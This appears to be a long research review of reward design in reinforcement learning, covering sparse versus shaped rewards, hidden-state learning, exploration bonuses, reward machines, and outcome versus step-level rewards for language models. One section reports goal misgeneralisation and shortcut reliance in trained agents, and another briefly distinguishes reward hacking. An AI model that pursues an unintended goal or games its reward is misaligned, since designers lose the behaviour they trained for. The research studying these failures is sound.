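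Changing the reward helped in both tasks. Allchin added potential-based shaping, using the oracle's state values as the potential. The probe gap rose to +0.30 in parity and +0.35 in the divisibility task, close to the +0.28 and +0.36 reached by networks that also had the true state as a training target.

Shaping can teach the agent the hidden state, but only if the potential differs between the two states before the end. If the even state has a higher potential than the odd one, the agent gains reward when a 1 makes the count even and loses reward when a 1 makes it odd, regardless of who chose the symbol. The reward then carries information about the state at every step. A potential equal to the exact probability of success under perfect play would give no hint about the count until the last step, because that probability is 75% from either state while at least one step remains. A designer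 who can calculate a potential from the hidden state already knows that state and could train the network to predict it.

### Larger counters and occasional hints

The number of hidden states grows with the divisor. Dividing by 11, for example, leaves 11 possible remainders, and the agent must track the current one. The next table shows PPO's results for different divisors, again averaged over five runs. The last column compares PPO's probe gap with that of a network that was also trained to predict the true state.

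| Divisor | Reward | Probe gap | Share of the gap reached with state training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | +0.26 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.36 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.24 | 52% |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.30 | 61% |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.33 | 55% |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.19 | 31% |

The decline isn't smooth, and results at 5 and 7 varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. But networks trained on reward alone clearly learned much less of the state at 11 than at 3. Training on the true state also raised the reward by 0.43 at 11 and by only 0.03 at 3.

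A designer who can't provide the true state may still be able to improve what the agent observes. With a divisor of 5, Allchin added a display that showed the current state 10% of the time and a random symbol otherwise. The agent couldn't tell which was which. If the display had one symbol for each of the five states, the correct one would appear 28% of the time and each of the others 18%. Even this weak signal was enough for the agent to reach a reward of 0.90 and a probe gap of +0.38. When the network also had to predict the next symbol on the display, these rose to 0.93 and +0.47. The prediction task helped more on strings longer than those in training, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

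In a comparison without the display, adding an action that left the state unchanged raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.89 and the gap from +0.17 to +0.27, probably because an agent that reaches a good state can then stay there. But the baseline comes from only three runs, and five runs of the same task in the table above averaged 0.72, so the extra action may have helped less than this comparison suggests.

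### Automata that never forget

Allchin also looked for a way to predict these failures before training. The best predictor was whether the task is a permutation automaton, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Parity is a permutation automaton because two strings that differ in parity still differ after the same symbol is added to both, so the agent can never forget what came before. By contrast, in divisibility by 2, a 0 leads to the accepting state from either state. The answer depends only on the last symbol, so that is all the agent needs to remember.

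The bucket game also requires little memory. If the agent tries the left bucket while it is open, the success opens the right one. If the left bucket is closed, the right one is already open. The right bucket is therefore open after any attempt on the left, so the agent only has to remember which bucket it tried last.

To test the predictor, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five networks on each with PPO. An automaton counted as a failure if the probe's average recovery was below 0.5. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed, but 20 of the 50 others also failed, so the absence of the permutation property doesn't rule out failure. The result held with a more flexible probe and with other cut-offs. The sample deliberately included many permutation automata, so the overall failure rate doesn't show how common such failures are in ordinary tasks.

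The networks usually earned low reward on automata whose state they did not learn. The median reward across these 106 automata was 0.48, and only two reached 0.85. On another 26 automata, the networks reached 0.85 and did learn the state, so high reward usually indicated in this sample that they had learned it. But these tasks offer few ways to score well without learning the state. High reward was a less reliable sign in tasks with a shortcut, such as the button task in *LatentGym*.

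A low reward doesn't show whether an agent failed to learn the hidden state or learned it but acted badly. In one task, where the string had to end in 1000, the reward was only 0.41 but the probe gap was high, at +0.62. The networks had encoded the state, so the agent needs better control. Another task used a 20-state automaton that Allchin reconstructed from a program that checks the last digit of a product barcode. The reward was also low, but the probe gap was just +0.03, so the agent hadn't learned the state. PPO learned all seven automata reconstructed from records of real processes, such as loan applications and hospital billing, and none of them had the permutation property.

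Even a high probe gap doesn't prove that the agent uses the information. In a task where the string had to end in 101, Allchin edited the activity of five networks as if the state had changed, and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed accordingly. In three of the networks, it did so more often than after a random edit of the same size, up to 47% of the time, but in the other two it did not.

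These results come from one author, using small recurrent networks with about 63,000 parameters and mostly two-symbol tasks. A preliminary version with Qwen2.5 language models, which had to choose each symbol without writing out any reasoning, gave different results. In a divisibility-by-7 task with eight steps and a control probability of 0.8, an agent that remembers only the last symbol can earn 71% of the best possible reward. Six training runs of a three-billion-parameter model first settled at 47% to 68%. Five later climbed to about 95% or more, but four of these then fell below random play and the fifth returned to its earlier level.

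### What a frequent reward supervises

In the parity task, the reward arrives once, at the end. Malegaonkar and colleagues varied how often the reward arrives and what the agent has to do to get it. In MysteryPath, the invisible-path game from the section on shaping, the path changes every episode, so the agent has to find it by trial and error each time.

The experimenters tested five kinds of recurrent network and one network without memory, with four versions of the reward. They trained each network without an exploration bonus, with E3B, and with NovelD. E3B gives a bonus at every step for observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode. NovelD gives a bonus only when the agent reaches a place for the first time in the episode and that place is more novel than the last. The table shows how often four of the networks completed the path, first without a bonus and then with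 E3B, averaged over ten runs.

| Network | Completion only (sparse) | Plus reward for progress (aligned) | Plus reward for re-entering known cells (distractor) | Minus penalty for leaving the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 14% → 17% | 26% → 18% | 6% → 18% | 0% → 17% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% → 34% | 44% → 31% | 2% → 34% | 0% → 31% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% → 63% | 67% → 65% | 2% → 62% | 0% → 58% |
| No memory | 6% → 0% | 5% → 1% | 1% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

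With the sparse reward and no bonus, none of the networks succeeded often. The E3B bonus made them all explore more, but their gains depended on how well they could remember what they found. GatedDeltaNet gained 46 percentage points, while the LSTM gained only 3. The network without memory got worse because it spent its time visiting new cells and couldn't use what it found there.

The agent has to remember the way to collect the aligned reward beyond the point where it last fell, so this reward trains the memory that the task requires. Adding E3B made four of the five networks with memory perform worse. NovelD interfered less and raised GatedDeltaNet from 67% to 82%.

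The distractor reward, which is about as frequent but requires no memory of the path, did not remove the need for an exploration bonus. With the distractor reward alone, every network with memory reached 7% or less. Adding the E3B bonus raised each one to roughly the level it reached with E3B and the sparse reward. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a frequent reward makes an exploration bonus unnecessary only if the reward directly supervises the memory the task needs.

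The two rewards differ in size as well as in what they supervise, which weakens the comparison. The distractor reward is 0.1/128 per step, 128 times smaller than the aligned reward, because a larger one could make collecting it more attractive than finishing the task. The experiment shows that frequency alone isn't enough, but not how a larger distractor would affect learning.

By teaching the agents to stop searching, the penalty also kept them from collecting the experience they needed to learn the state. Without a bonus, they didn't reach the goal in any evaluation over 20 million steps. With a bonus, they reached it for the first time within 10,000 steps in the runs that the experimenters examined. The bonus didn't have to exceed the penalty. E3B's bonus averaged about 2.6 times the penalty per step and NovelD's only 0.3 times, but GatedDeltaNet recovered about equally well with both.

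### Paying for each symbol or at the end

Malegaonkar and colleagues changed only the timing of the reward in a second game, TinyReproduce. The agent sees ten symbols, one at a time, and then must repeat them in reverse order. The first mistake ends the episode. One version gives a reward of 0.1 for each correct symbol as the agent produces it, and the other gives the same total at the end.

The timing made almost no difference to the final results:

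| Network | Perfect recall, paid per symbol | Perfect recall, paid at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 91% | 90% |
| LSTM | 91% | 91% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 35% | 33% |
| Mamba-2 | 1% | 1% |
| RetNet | 0% | 0% |

Both networks learned slightly faster when rewarded per symbol than when rewarded at the end. The GRU typically reached 50% recall after 1.8 million steps instead of 2.2 million, and the LSTM after 1.2 million instead of 1.5 million.

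This is limited evidence for final totals. Because the game stops at the first mistake, a total of 0.6 can only mean that the first six symbols were right and the seventh was wrong. The learner can therefore recover every step reward from the total, which is impossible in most tasks. The episodes are also only 19 steps long. The experiment shows that these networks could handle a short delay when the total contained the same information as the step rewards.

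The results also show that an architecture with more memory capacity in one task doesn't necessarily have more in another. GatedDeltaNet and RetNet gained the most from exploration in MysteryPath, but the simpler GRU and LSTM were far better at exact recall.

### Reward machines and two kinds of sparsity

Malegaonkar and colleagues explain these patterns using reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine is a finite automaton that takes events in a task as input and outputs the reward. Its current state stores the information about past events needed to determine that reward. A machine for parity needs two states, because the reward depends on whether the count is even or odd when the episode ends.

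A reward machine for MysteryPath needs only one state. It gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal and doesn't have to store where the agent fell, even though the agent needs that information to succeed. Malegaonkar and colleagues call such a reward structurally sparse.

A machine encodes a task if it gives every policy the right expected return. It is perfect if its state, together with the current observation and action, contains everything from the past that helps to predict the next observation and reward. A reward is structurally dense if some machine encodes the task and every machine that encodes it is perfect. Otherwise, the reward is structurally sparse.

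A one-cell version of MysteryPath shows the difference. The agent can go left or right, and one direction is a trap. After a fall, the agent should go the other way, but it sees the same thing whether it fell on the left or the right. The one-state machine rewards the agent correctly in both cases, but it can't predict in which case the agent will fall again if it goes left.

Potential sparsity concerns whether the immediate reward indicates the right action. The definition uses an agent that knows the machine's state and always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward, breaking ties at random. If some potential-based shaping reward would improve this agent's return, the original reward is potentially sparse. Otherwise, it is potentially dense.

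The third game in the study, MemoryS13, is an example of potential sparsity. An object near the start indicates which of two objects the agent should choose at the end of a corridor. In a simplified version, the agent begins with four actions, and only one of them lets it look at the first object. None of the four gives an immediate reward, so the short-sighted agent looks a quarter of the time. It always chooses correctly after looking, but otherwise it has to guess. Its success rate is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, and a shaping reward for looking would raise it to 100%.

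In the full game, the GRU, LSTM and RetNet succeeded 49% to 50% of the time without a bonus, about the same as guessing. With the E3B bonus, they reached 91% to 98%. Once the agent has looked, it only has to remember which of two objects it saw, and even the weaker networks could do that. These results fit the theory, although the classification as structurally dense holds only for the simplified version. In the full game, different parts of the corridor look the same, so a machine that tracks only the object can't predict what the agent will see next.

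TinyReproduce fits less well. When the reward comes at the end, the task is potentially sparse. After six correct symbols, a deliberate mistake brings a reward of 0.6 at once, while a correct symbol brings nothing yet. From that label, a designer would expect that a bonus might help, but neither bonus did. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the fixed order of the observations, which means the agent can't find anything new by acting differently.

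The two definitions also can't predict whether a network will learn the state. By the same reasoning, parity is dense in both senses. Any machine that gives the correct reward has to track the count, and an agent that is given the count can play perfectly by considering only the immediate reward, since only the last symbol matters. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove that maximizing immediate reward is optimal whenever a reward is dense in both senses. But the theorem assumes that the agent already has the machine's state, and A2C never learned that state in parity. The definitions describe what the reward depends on, but the learning signal also depends on how much an early action still matters at the end.

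### Whether sparse reward erases what a network encodes

A network trained on reward could lack the hidden state because it never learned it or because training removed it, and the two problems need different remedies. Allchin's GRUs started with random weights, so a low probe gap at the end of training more likely means that they never learned the hidden state.

The Qwen2.5 experiments are a better test of whether information about the state is lost during training, because a pretrained model can encode part of the state from the start. In the eight-step task, the probe identified the state with 87% accuracy before training, compared with 14% to 20% for guessing. One run later collapsed to a reward below that of random play, but the probe's accuracy was still 78%, so most of the information remained. In other runs, the probe's accuracy rose and fell without following the reward. In one successful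 run, it was 100% at one point and 46% at another, only 15 updates apart.

Malegaonkar and colleagues tested whether an exploration bonus improves what the network encodes. In MysteryPath, they trained probes to predict whether a neighbouring cell that the agent had tried was on the path, and they expected the bonus to make this easier. With the E3B bonus, GatedDeltaNet's success rate rose from 17% to 63%, but its probe score rose by only 0.016, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scores of the GRU and LSTM fell slightly.

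The probes covered only two runs per network, and their controls showed further problems. In MysteryPath, a probe given only the current screen scored 0.58, because the screen marks cells the agent has tried. In MemoryS13, a probe identified the object from the GRU's activity with a score of 0.93, even though every run without a bonus failed the task. An untrained network scored 0.94 or more, so the GRU's score doesn't show that it had learned to remember the object. Neither study shows that sparse reward erases a state the network has already learned.

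### Rewarding a gift that nobody sees

The hidden state can also include another agent's behaviour. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put two agents in a small grid with two locked doors and a single key. Each agent earns a reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. The first agent therefore has to drop the key after using it. The second agent sees only the nine cells around it, so when it finds the key, it can't tell whether its partner left it there.

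None of the nine algorithms tested learned to cooperate reliably, and all of them ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Some agents learned to open their own doors and then kept the key. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help.

Giving each agent its own last action as an input did help. A recurrent network could then keep a record of having dropped the key and connect it with the later shared reward. As with Allchin's display, better observations made the same reward more useful. Simple policy-gradient agents with this input did much better than random, although their success varied widely, and the more elaborate algorithms still failed.

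Malenfant and Richards then tried to solve the problem by changing the reward, using the agents that could see their last action. In one version, an agent received an extra reward the first time it dropped the key after opening its door. This directly rewarded the step that the agents had trouble learning, and their joint success rose faster than before. But Malenfant and Richards report that the agents still struggled. One likely reason is that the shared reward also requires the partner to find and use the key, and the partner is still learning too.

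In another version, an agent lost points for every step it kept the key after opening its door. The best response is to drop the key as soon as the door is open, but the agents seemed to avoid the key altogether, much as the agents in MysteryPath stopped searching for the path. An agent that never picks up the key avoids the penalty, but it also never opens its door, so it can't learn that it should drop the key afterwards.

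## Which rewards produce behaviour that carries over to new situations

An agent can earn all the available reward in training and still behave badly elsewhere, because several rules may earn that same reward. Experiments have found that the rule an agent learns depends heavily on factors other than the form of its reward, such as which features of the task stand out, what the agent learned earlier, and whether it learns to predict as well as to act. Few experiments change only the reward and then test the agents in new situations.

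### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A designer who wants an agent to fetch red objects might train it in mazes that each contain one object, a red cross. The agent could learn to go to red things, to crosses, only to red crosses, or to whatever object is in the maze. All four rules earn the same reward in every training maze, so more training of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Similarly, total reward can't show how much each of two steps earned if the steps always occur together.

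The designer then puts the agent in a maze with a red ring and a blue cross, and the agent takes the shortest route to the blue cross. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that the designer didn't intend. An agent that got lost in the new maze would also have failed to generalise, but it would have lost its competence. The example also differs from reward hacking, because the reward was correct in every training maze.

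Reporting the reward as a running total or a pass, or adding a bonus for approaching the cross, would not distinguish between the four rules, because they all produce the same behaviour in these mazes and therefore the same reports. A different report might still change which rule the agent happens to learn. To make the reward distinguish between the rules, the designer needs mazes where they lead the agent to different objects.

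### 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used mazes like these to study which goals agents learn. Their objects came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then copied each agent and trained each copy on a second object, either red or black. This gave 108 agents, 96 of which had trained on two goals in sequence. Every agent earned 1 point for reaching its current goal and lost 0.1 points for each step that did not reach it.

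Each test maze contained two objects. Some objects had a colour or shape that was new to all the agents. The experimenters ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The experimenters used the results from three quarters of an agent's pairs to give each object a rating, similar to a chess rating. These ratings predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

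Shape influenced these choices more than colour did. Cross was the most influential feature and black the least. Earlier studies had found a similar preference for shape in convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network these agents used. After the second stage, agents also still tended to choose objects with features of their first goal, even if the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more influential, and the second goal's new feature became less influential than it would otherwise have been.

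Brown and Young predict these choices with a method called latent policy gradients, which draws on models of how animals associate cues with outcomes. It gives each colour and shape a hidden value, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values. Each stage of training moves the goal object's value to a fixed target, here about 1.43, mostly by changing the values of the most salient features. If two objects have values v₁ and v₂, the chances that the agent reaches the first, the second or neither are in the ratio e^(v₁) : e^(v₂) : 1.

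The table applies the fitted model to an agent trained on red crosses.

| Feature | Value before training | Change | Value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | −0.27 | +1.90 | 1.63 |
| Red | −1.11 | +0.92 | −0.19 |
| Blue | −0.92 | −0.13 | −1.05 |
| Ring | −0.92 | −0.23 | −1.15 |

A blue cross is now worth 1.63 − 1.05 = 0.58, and a red ring is worth −0.19 − 1.15 = −1.34. The model therefore predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross first in nearly 60% of episodes, the red ring first in 9%, and neither in the remaining third.

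The model also explains why an earlier goal can hold back a later one. If the agent has already trained on blue crosses, a red cross is worth 0.15 before the agent has earned a reward for one. Its value then has to rise by only 1.28, and red gains 0.42 instead of 0.92.

Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It predicted the more frequent choice in 87.7% of pairs where the agent had a clear preference. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3%, so earlier training clearly matters. But a version that used both goals and not their order was right in 87.1%, so the order of the stages accounts for little of the overall pattern.

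All 298 agents had the same reward formula, so the study can't show whether a different form of reward would have changed their preferences. Each agent also came from a single training run, with one algorithm and one type of network.

### Atari games made easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested agents on easier versions of the games the agents had trained on. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in the easier version the cars stand still. An agent that has learned what the game requires should do at least as well on the easier version as on the original.

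In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents relied on this cue. Delfosse and colleagues removed it by freezing the opponent whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent, which makes no difference to a player who watches the ball. An agent that scores lower after this change may have the right goal but rely on the wrong information, so a lower score isn't enough to show goal misgeneralisation.

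Across 17 games and about 30 variations, every type of agent scored lower on the modified games. The experimenters also compared agents with people on 15 games, using one variation of each. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms they tested, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the others lost more. About 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes before the tests. They scored higher on the modified version in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze.

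Agents that received a list of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels coped well with changes of colour, and a version that used decision trees lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to the rules still caused large losses. All these agents learned from the scores of the same games, so the form of the reward is unlikely to explain why some coped better.

The comparison favours people in one respect, because they could learn during the 15 minutes they played each modified game, while the agents had stopped learning. Some of the agents' losses may also come from unfamiliar images rather than shortcuts. For example, a road full of parked cars is easy to cross, but the network has never processed an image like it.

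### Predicting reward or only choosing the best action

Agents that use the same rewards differently can also learn different things. In *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, Lehnert, Littman and Frank compare the state representations of agents that learn to predict rewards with those of agents that learn only what they need to choose the best action. These representations determine which states an agent treats as the same.

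In one three-by-three grid, an agent earns a point for moving from the middle column into the right one. Moving right is the best action everywhere, so an agent can treat all nine cells as a single state and still earn the maximum. Lehnert and colleagues call this representation reward-maximising. An agent that treats each column as one state can also predict the rewards for any series of moves. If it starts in the left column and moves right, up and right, it can predict rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The agent with a single state can't, because that state doesn't distinguish between the columns.

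The three-column representation is reward-predictive. Formally, a representation φ has this property if, for every state s and every series of actions a₁, …, aₜ,

E[(R₁, …, Rₜ) | s, a₁, …, aₜ] = E[(R₁, …, Rₜ) | φ(s), a₁, …, aₜ]

In words, knowing only the group a state belongs to gives the same expected rewards as knowing the state itself.

If the designer then moves the reward to another column and adds a barrier, the agent has to go left from some columns and right from others. The agent with three states only has to learn a new action for each column, but the agent with one state can't represent the new policy.

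To test this more generally, Lehnert and colleagues scored all 21,147 ways of grouping nine states on one task, then tried the top 5% by each criterion on other tasks with different rewards and different effects of actions. On average, agents using the groupings that best predicted reward in the first task earned more in the new ones. In small mazes, this advantage shrank when the groupings could have only three states, because an agent in a maze needs to know its position more precisely than three states allow.

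In another simulation, agents faced 20 tasks, each built from one of two hidden groupings. The agent that looked for reward-predictive groupings stored only those two, while the agent that looked for reward-maximising groupings had to store at least four or five to earn the maximum reward, because a grouping that worked in one task often failed in the next.

The agents in these two simulations had either complete information about the task or enough to score each grouping. In a third simulation, they learned by trial and error in five mazes whose states included an irrelevant detail, such as whether a cell was light or dark. After two mazes, the reward-predictive agent had learned which details to ignore. It learned the other three mazes faster, even when the maze was a mirror image of the one where it had learned to ignore that detail. The reward-maximising agent gained an advantage only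 in the third maze, which was identical to the first.

Learning to predict also helped in Allchin's experiments, where networks that had to predict a display did better on strings longer than those in training. But a reward-predictive representation helps only if the new task has a similar structure. A representation based on columns is of no use in a world arranged in rows, and an agent that has learned to ignore the difference between light and dark will fail if that difference later affects reward.

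### Sparse reward first, then shaping

In *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) began with a sparse reward and later added potential-based shaping. They took the idea from toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals. As with any potential-based shaping, a lasting benefit can come only from what the agent experiences and learns during training.

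A follow-up, *From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compared this schedule with sparse reward throughout, shaping throughout, and shaping followed by sparse reward. The shaping reward depended on the agent's distance from the goal. In schedules that changed the type of reward, the change came after roughly one, two or three twelfths of training. The table shows some of the scores, each averaged over at least six training runs. Scores are comparable only within a row.

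| Task | Sparse throughout | Shaped throughout | Sparse, then shaped (early, middle and late switch) | Shaped, then sparse (best of three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching a target | 0 | 64 | 66, 66, 94 | 0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 143 | 140 | 139, 63, 169 | 142 |
| Cross-shaped maze, one of three goals | 58 | 69 | 70, 77, 75 | 57 |
| Playroom maze | 18 | 19 | 23, 22, 26 | 18 |

Starting with sparse reward gave the highest score on every task, but the results depended heavily on when the switch happened. With an early or middle switch, the robot arm did hardly better than with shaping throughout. With a middle switch, the landing agents did much worse on average, and their results varied greatly between runs. This schedule also had an advantage in the comparison because the best of its three switch times was chosen, while the other two schedules had only one version each.

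To test transfer, the experimenters placed agents trained in a three-dimensional maze in a version with three new wall textures. In the cross-shaped maze, they added a goal that hadn't appeared in training. The agents that had started with sparse reward did best in both tests. But they had also done best in the familiar settings, so they may have just learned the original task better. To show better transfer, the experimenters would need to show that these agents' performance fell less when the setting changed, or compare agents that had performed equally well in training.

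Park and colleagues offer an explanation based on wide minima, where small changes to the trained network's weights have little effect on its loss. Other studies have linked wide minima to better generalisation, but the robot arm measurements don't fit this explanation. Lower sharpness means a wider minimum, yet the agents with sparse reward throughout had a sharpness of 0.09 and never succeeded, while the most successful agents had a sharpness of 0.61.

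### One hard goal and no reward

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) used no reward. They gave the agent one observation of the goal state, such as a block in the correct bin, and the agent tried to reach that state in every episode.

The agent learned by contrastive reinforcement learning. One network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a possible future state. Training makes the two lists similar if the agent reached that state soon after taking the action, and different if the state was picked at random. The agent then learns to choose actions whose lists are similar to the goal's. It can therefore learn from every episode, including those that end far from the goal.

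In three of the four tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins or insert a peg into a hole. Random movement never succeeded at any of them in 600,000 episodes. The single-goal agents first succeeded after an average of about 3,200 episodes with the lid, 9,300 with the block and 15,900 with the peg. They learned to move the arm, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. Agents that used a standard algorithm with a detailed, hand-designed reward rarely reached the goal, although the reward they collected rose during training.

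The single-goal agents also did better than agents that had practised on a range of easy and hard goals. To test how well the learned behaviour carried over, Liu and colleagues moved the lid or the peg by up to five centimetres in each direction, either at the start of an episode or partway through. The single-goal agents did better in three of the four tests, perhaps because they had encountered more varied situations in training. The tests didn't include the agents with the detailed reward, so they don't show whether such a reward makes behaviour less robust.

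These results also depend on the learning method. When Liu and colleagues replaced the two networks with a single network that took in the state, action and goal together, training on a single goal stopped working well. They don't have a theory of why the original version explores so effectively.

### Learning before the reward arrives

Psychologists had found much earlier that animals can learn without reward. In maze experiments associated with Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, one group of rats never found food, a second found it at the end of every run, and a third began without food and received it later. According to Park and colleagues, the third group did better than both others once the food appeared. These rats had learned the layout of the maze while they wandered, which Tolman called latent learning. They had little reason to use this knowledge until there was food to reach, so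 their earlier performance was a poor indication of what they had learned.

Food at the end of a maze is a sparse reward, but Park and colleagues compare the rats that always found it with agents that receive dense reward. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a period of exploration before any reward than for sparse reward before shaping.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*. They used GRPO, a training algorithm that generates several answers to each question and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to produce the correct one. In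 the first, unrewarded phase, the researchers gave every answer an advantage of 1 without checking it. They then trained the model with rewards as usual.

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Unrewarded phase only | Rewarded training only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
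| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

The unrewarded phase improved every model, but adding it before rewarded training raised the average by only 0.4 to 3.1 points. Some results got worse, including the Llama 3B model's accuracy on the Minerva set, which fell from 23.2% with rewarded training alone to 16.5% with both phases. The largest average gain, for Qwen 1.5B, came mostly from two small sets of competition problems, where the model solved about five more problems in total. Xiong and colleagues list 500 training steps for each kind of training. If the two-phase models completed both in full, they trained for twice as many steps as the models they were compared with.

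The results for models that operate websites and phone apps were also mixed. On one test of long phone tasks, the smaller model chose the right step 50.6% of the time after both phases, compared with 45.4% after rewarded training alone. The larger model's score fell from 56.9% before any training to about 51% either way.

Xiong and colleagues prove that the unrewarded phase can't make a model worse on average. Training keeps the model that generates the answers close to a reference model, and the proof relies on the strong assumption that it already favours better words more strongly than the reference model does. If the two models are identical, as they usually are when training starts, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

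Setting every advantage to 1 can also favour some answers over others. The training formula divides each answer's contribution by its length. With equal advantages, the first update on each batch has the same average effect as rewarding each answer with one divided by its length, which favours short answers. This may help models that ramble or run out of space. Llama 8B improved from 23.0% to 64.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without feedback on which answers were right. It could probably already solve many of the problems but failed to give usable answers.

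The experiments covered only GRPO and models with up to eight billion parameters. The comparison with rats is also loose, because a rat wandering through a maze learns where the corridors lead, while a language model training on its own unchecked answers gets no new information about whether they are right. The model's gains in this phase must therefore come from making better use of what it already knows.

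## Training language models with outcome, turn-level and step-level rewards

GRPO, the algorithm that Xiong and colleagues used, normally gives a language model one reward for each complete answer. The answer may contain a long chain of reasoning or, if the model uses tools, dozens of turns (each a message or tool call and the response to it). Researchers have tried to improve on this by giving each turn or reasoning step its own reward, with clear gains in some experiments and losses in others. Theory and the results so far suggest that the extra rewards help most when few of the turns affect the outcome and the rewards identify those turns accurately.

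### One reward for every token

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each attempt at a question relative to the other attempts. The table shows four attempts at a question that requires a web search. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Attempt | Tokens | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds the right page at once | 200 | 1 | +1 |
| B: makes two pointless searches, then finds the page | 400 | 1 | +1 |
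| C: guesses without searching | 100 | 0 | −1 |
| D: finds the right page but misreads a date | 300 | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so a correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong one has an advantage of −1. GRPO assigns this advantage to every token the model wrote in the attempt. Training then makes all the tokens in A and B more likely and all those in C and D less likely. It therefore reinforces the pointless searches in B as much as the search that worked, and penalizes the good search in D as much as the misreading of the date.

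Over many questions, these errors partly cancel, as they do with REINFORCE. But if all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the standard deviation is 0, so the algorithm sets every advantage to 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. On a hard task where almost every attempt fails, this can waste most of the training data.

If each turn has its own reward, tokens in the same attempt can have different advantages. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, GTPO, that does this. The last turn earns 1 if the final answer is correct, and any turn with a formatting error loses 0.1. GTPO then compares the discounted return from each turn onwards with the average for all turns in all attempts.

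Suppose one attempt makes a formatting error in its first turn and gives the correct answer in its third. Its rewards are −0.1, 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, its returns are 0.71, 0.9 and 1. A second attempt has three well-formatted turns but a wrong answer, so its returns are all 0. The six returns average 0.435, with a standard deviation of 0.443. The turns of the first attempt therefore have advantages of 0.62, 1.05 and 1.27, and those of the second have −0.98 each. The last turn of the successful attempt gets about twice as much credit as the first. This difference comes only from the formatting penalty and the discount, because the method doesn't check whether the reasoning in the middle turn was good.

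### Choosing between answers and training a model

Early comparisons of outcome and process supervision used mathematics problems, where people can check each line of a solution. Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that the two led to similar final performance on school mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. People provided 800,000 labels for the steps in 75,000 solutions, marking each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. A process reward model learned to predict these labels, and an outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution's final answer was right.

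Lightman and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of many solutions written by a fixed language model. The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

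The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They trained every small reward model on the same solutions, using the large process reward model instead of humans to label them. Process supervision again did better at every amount of data they tested. Outcome supervision did worse partly because checking only the final answer marks a solution as correct even if it reached that answer through faulty reasoning.

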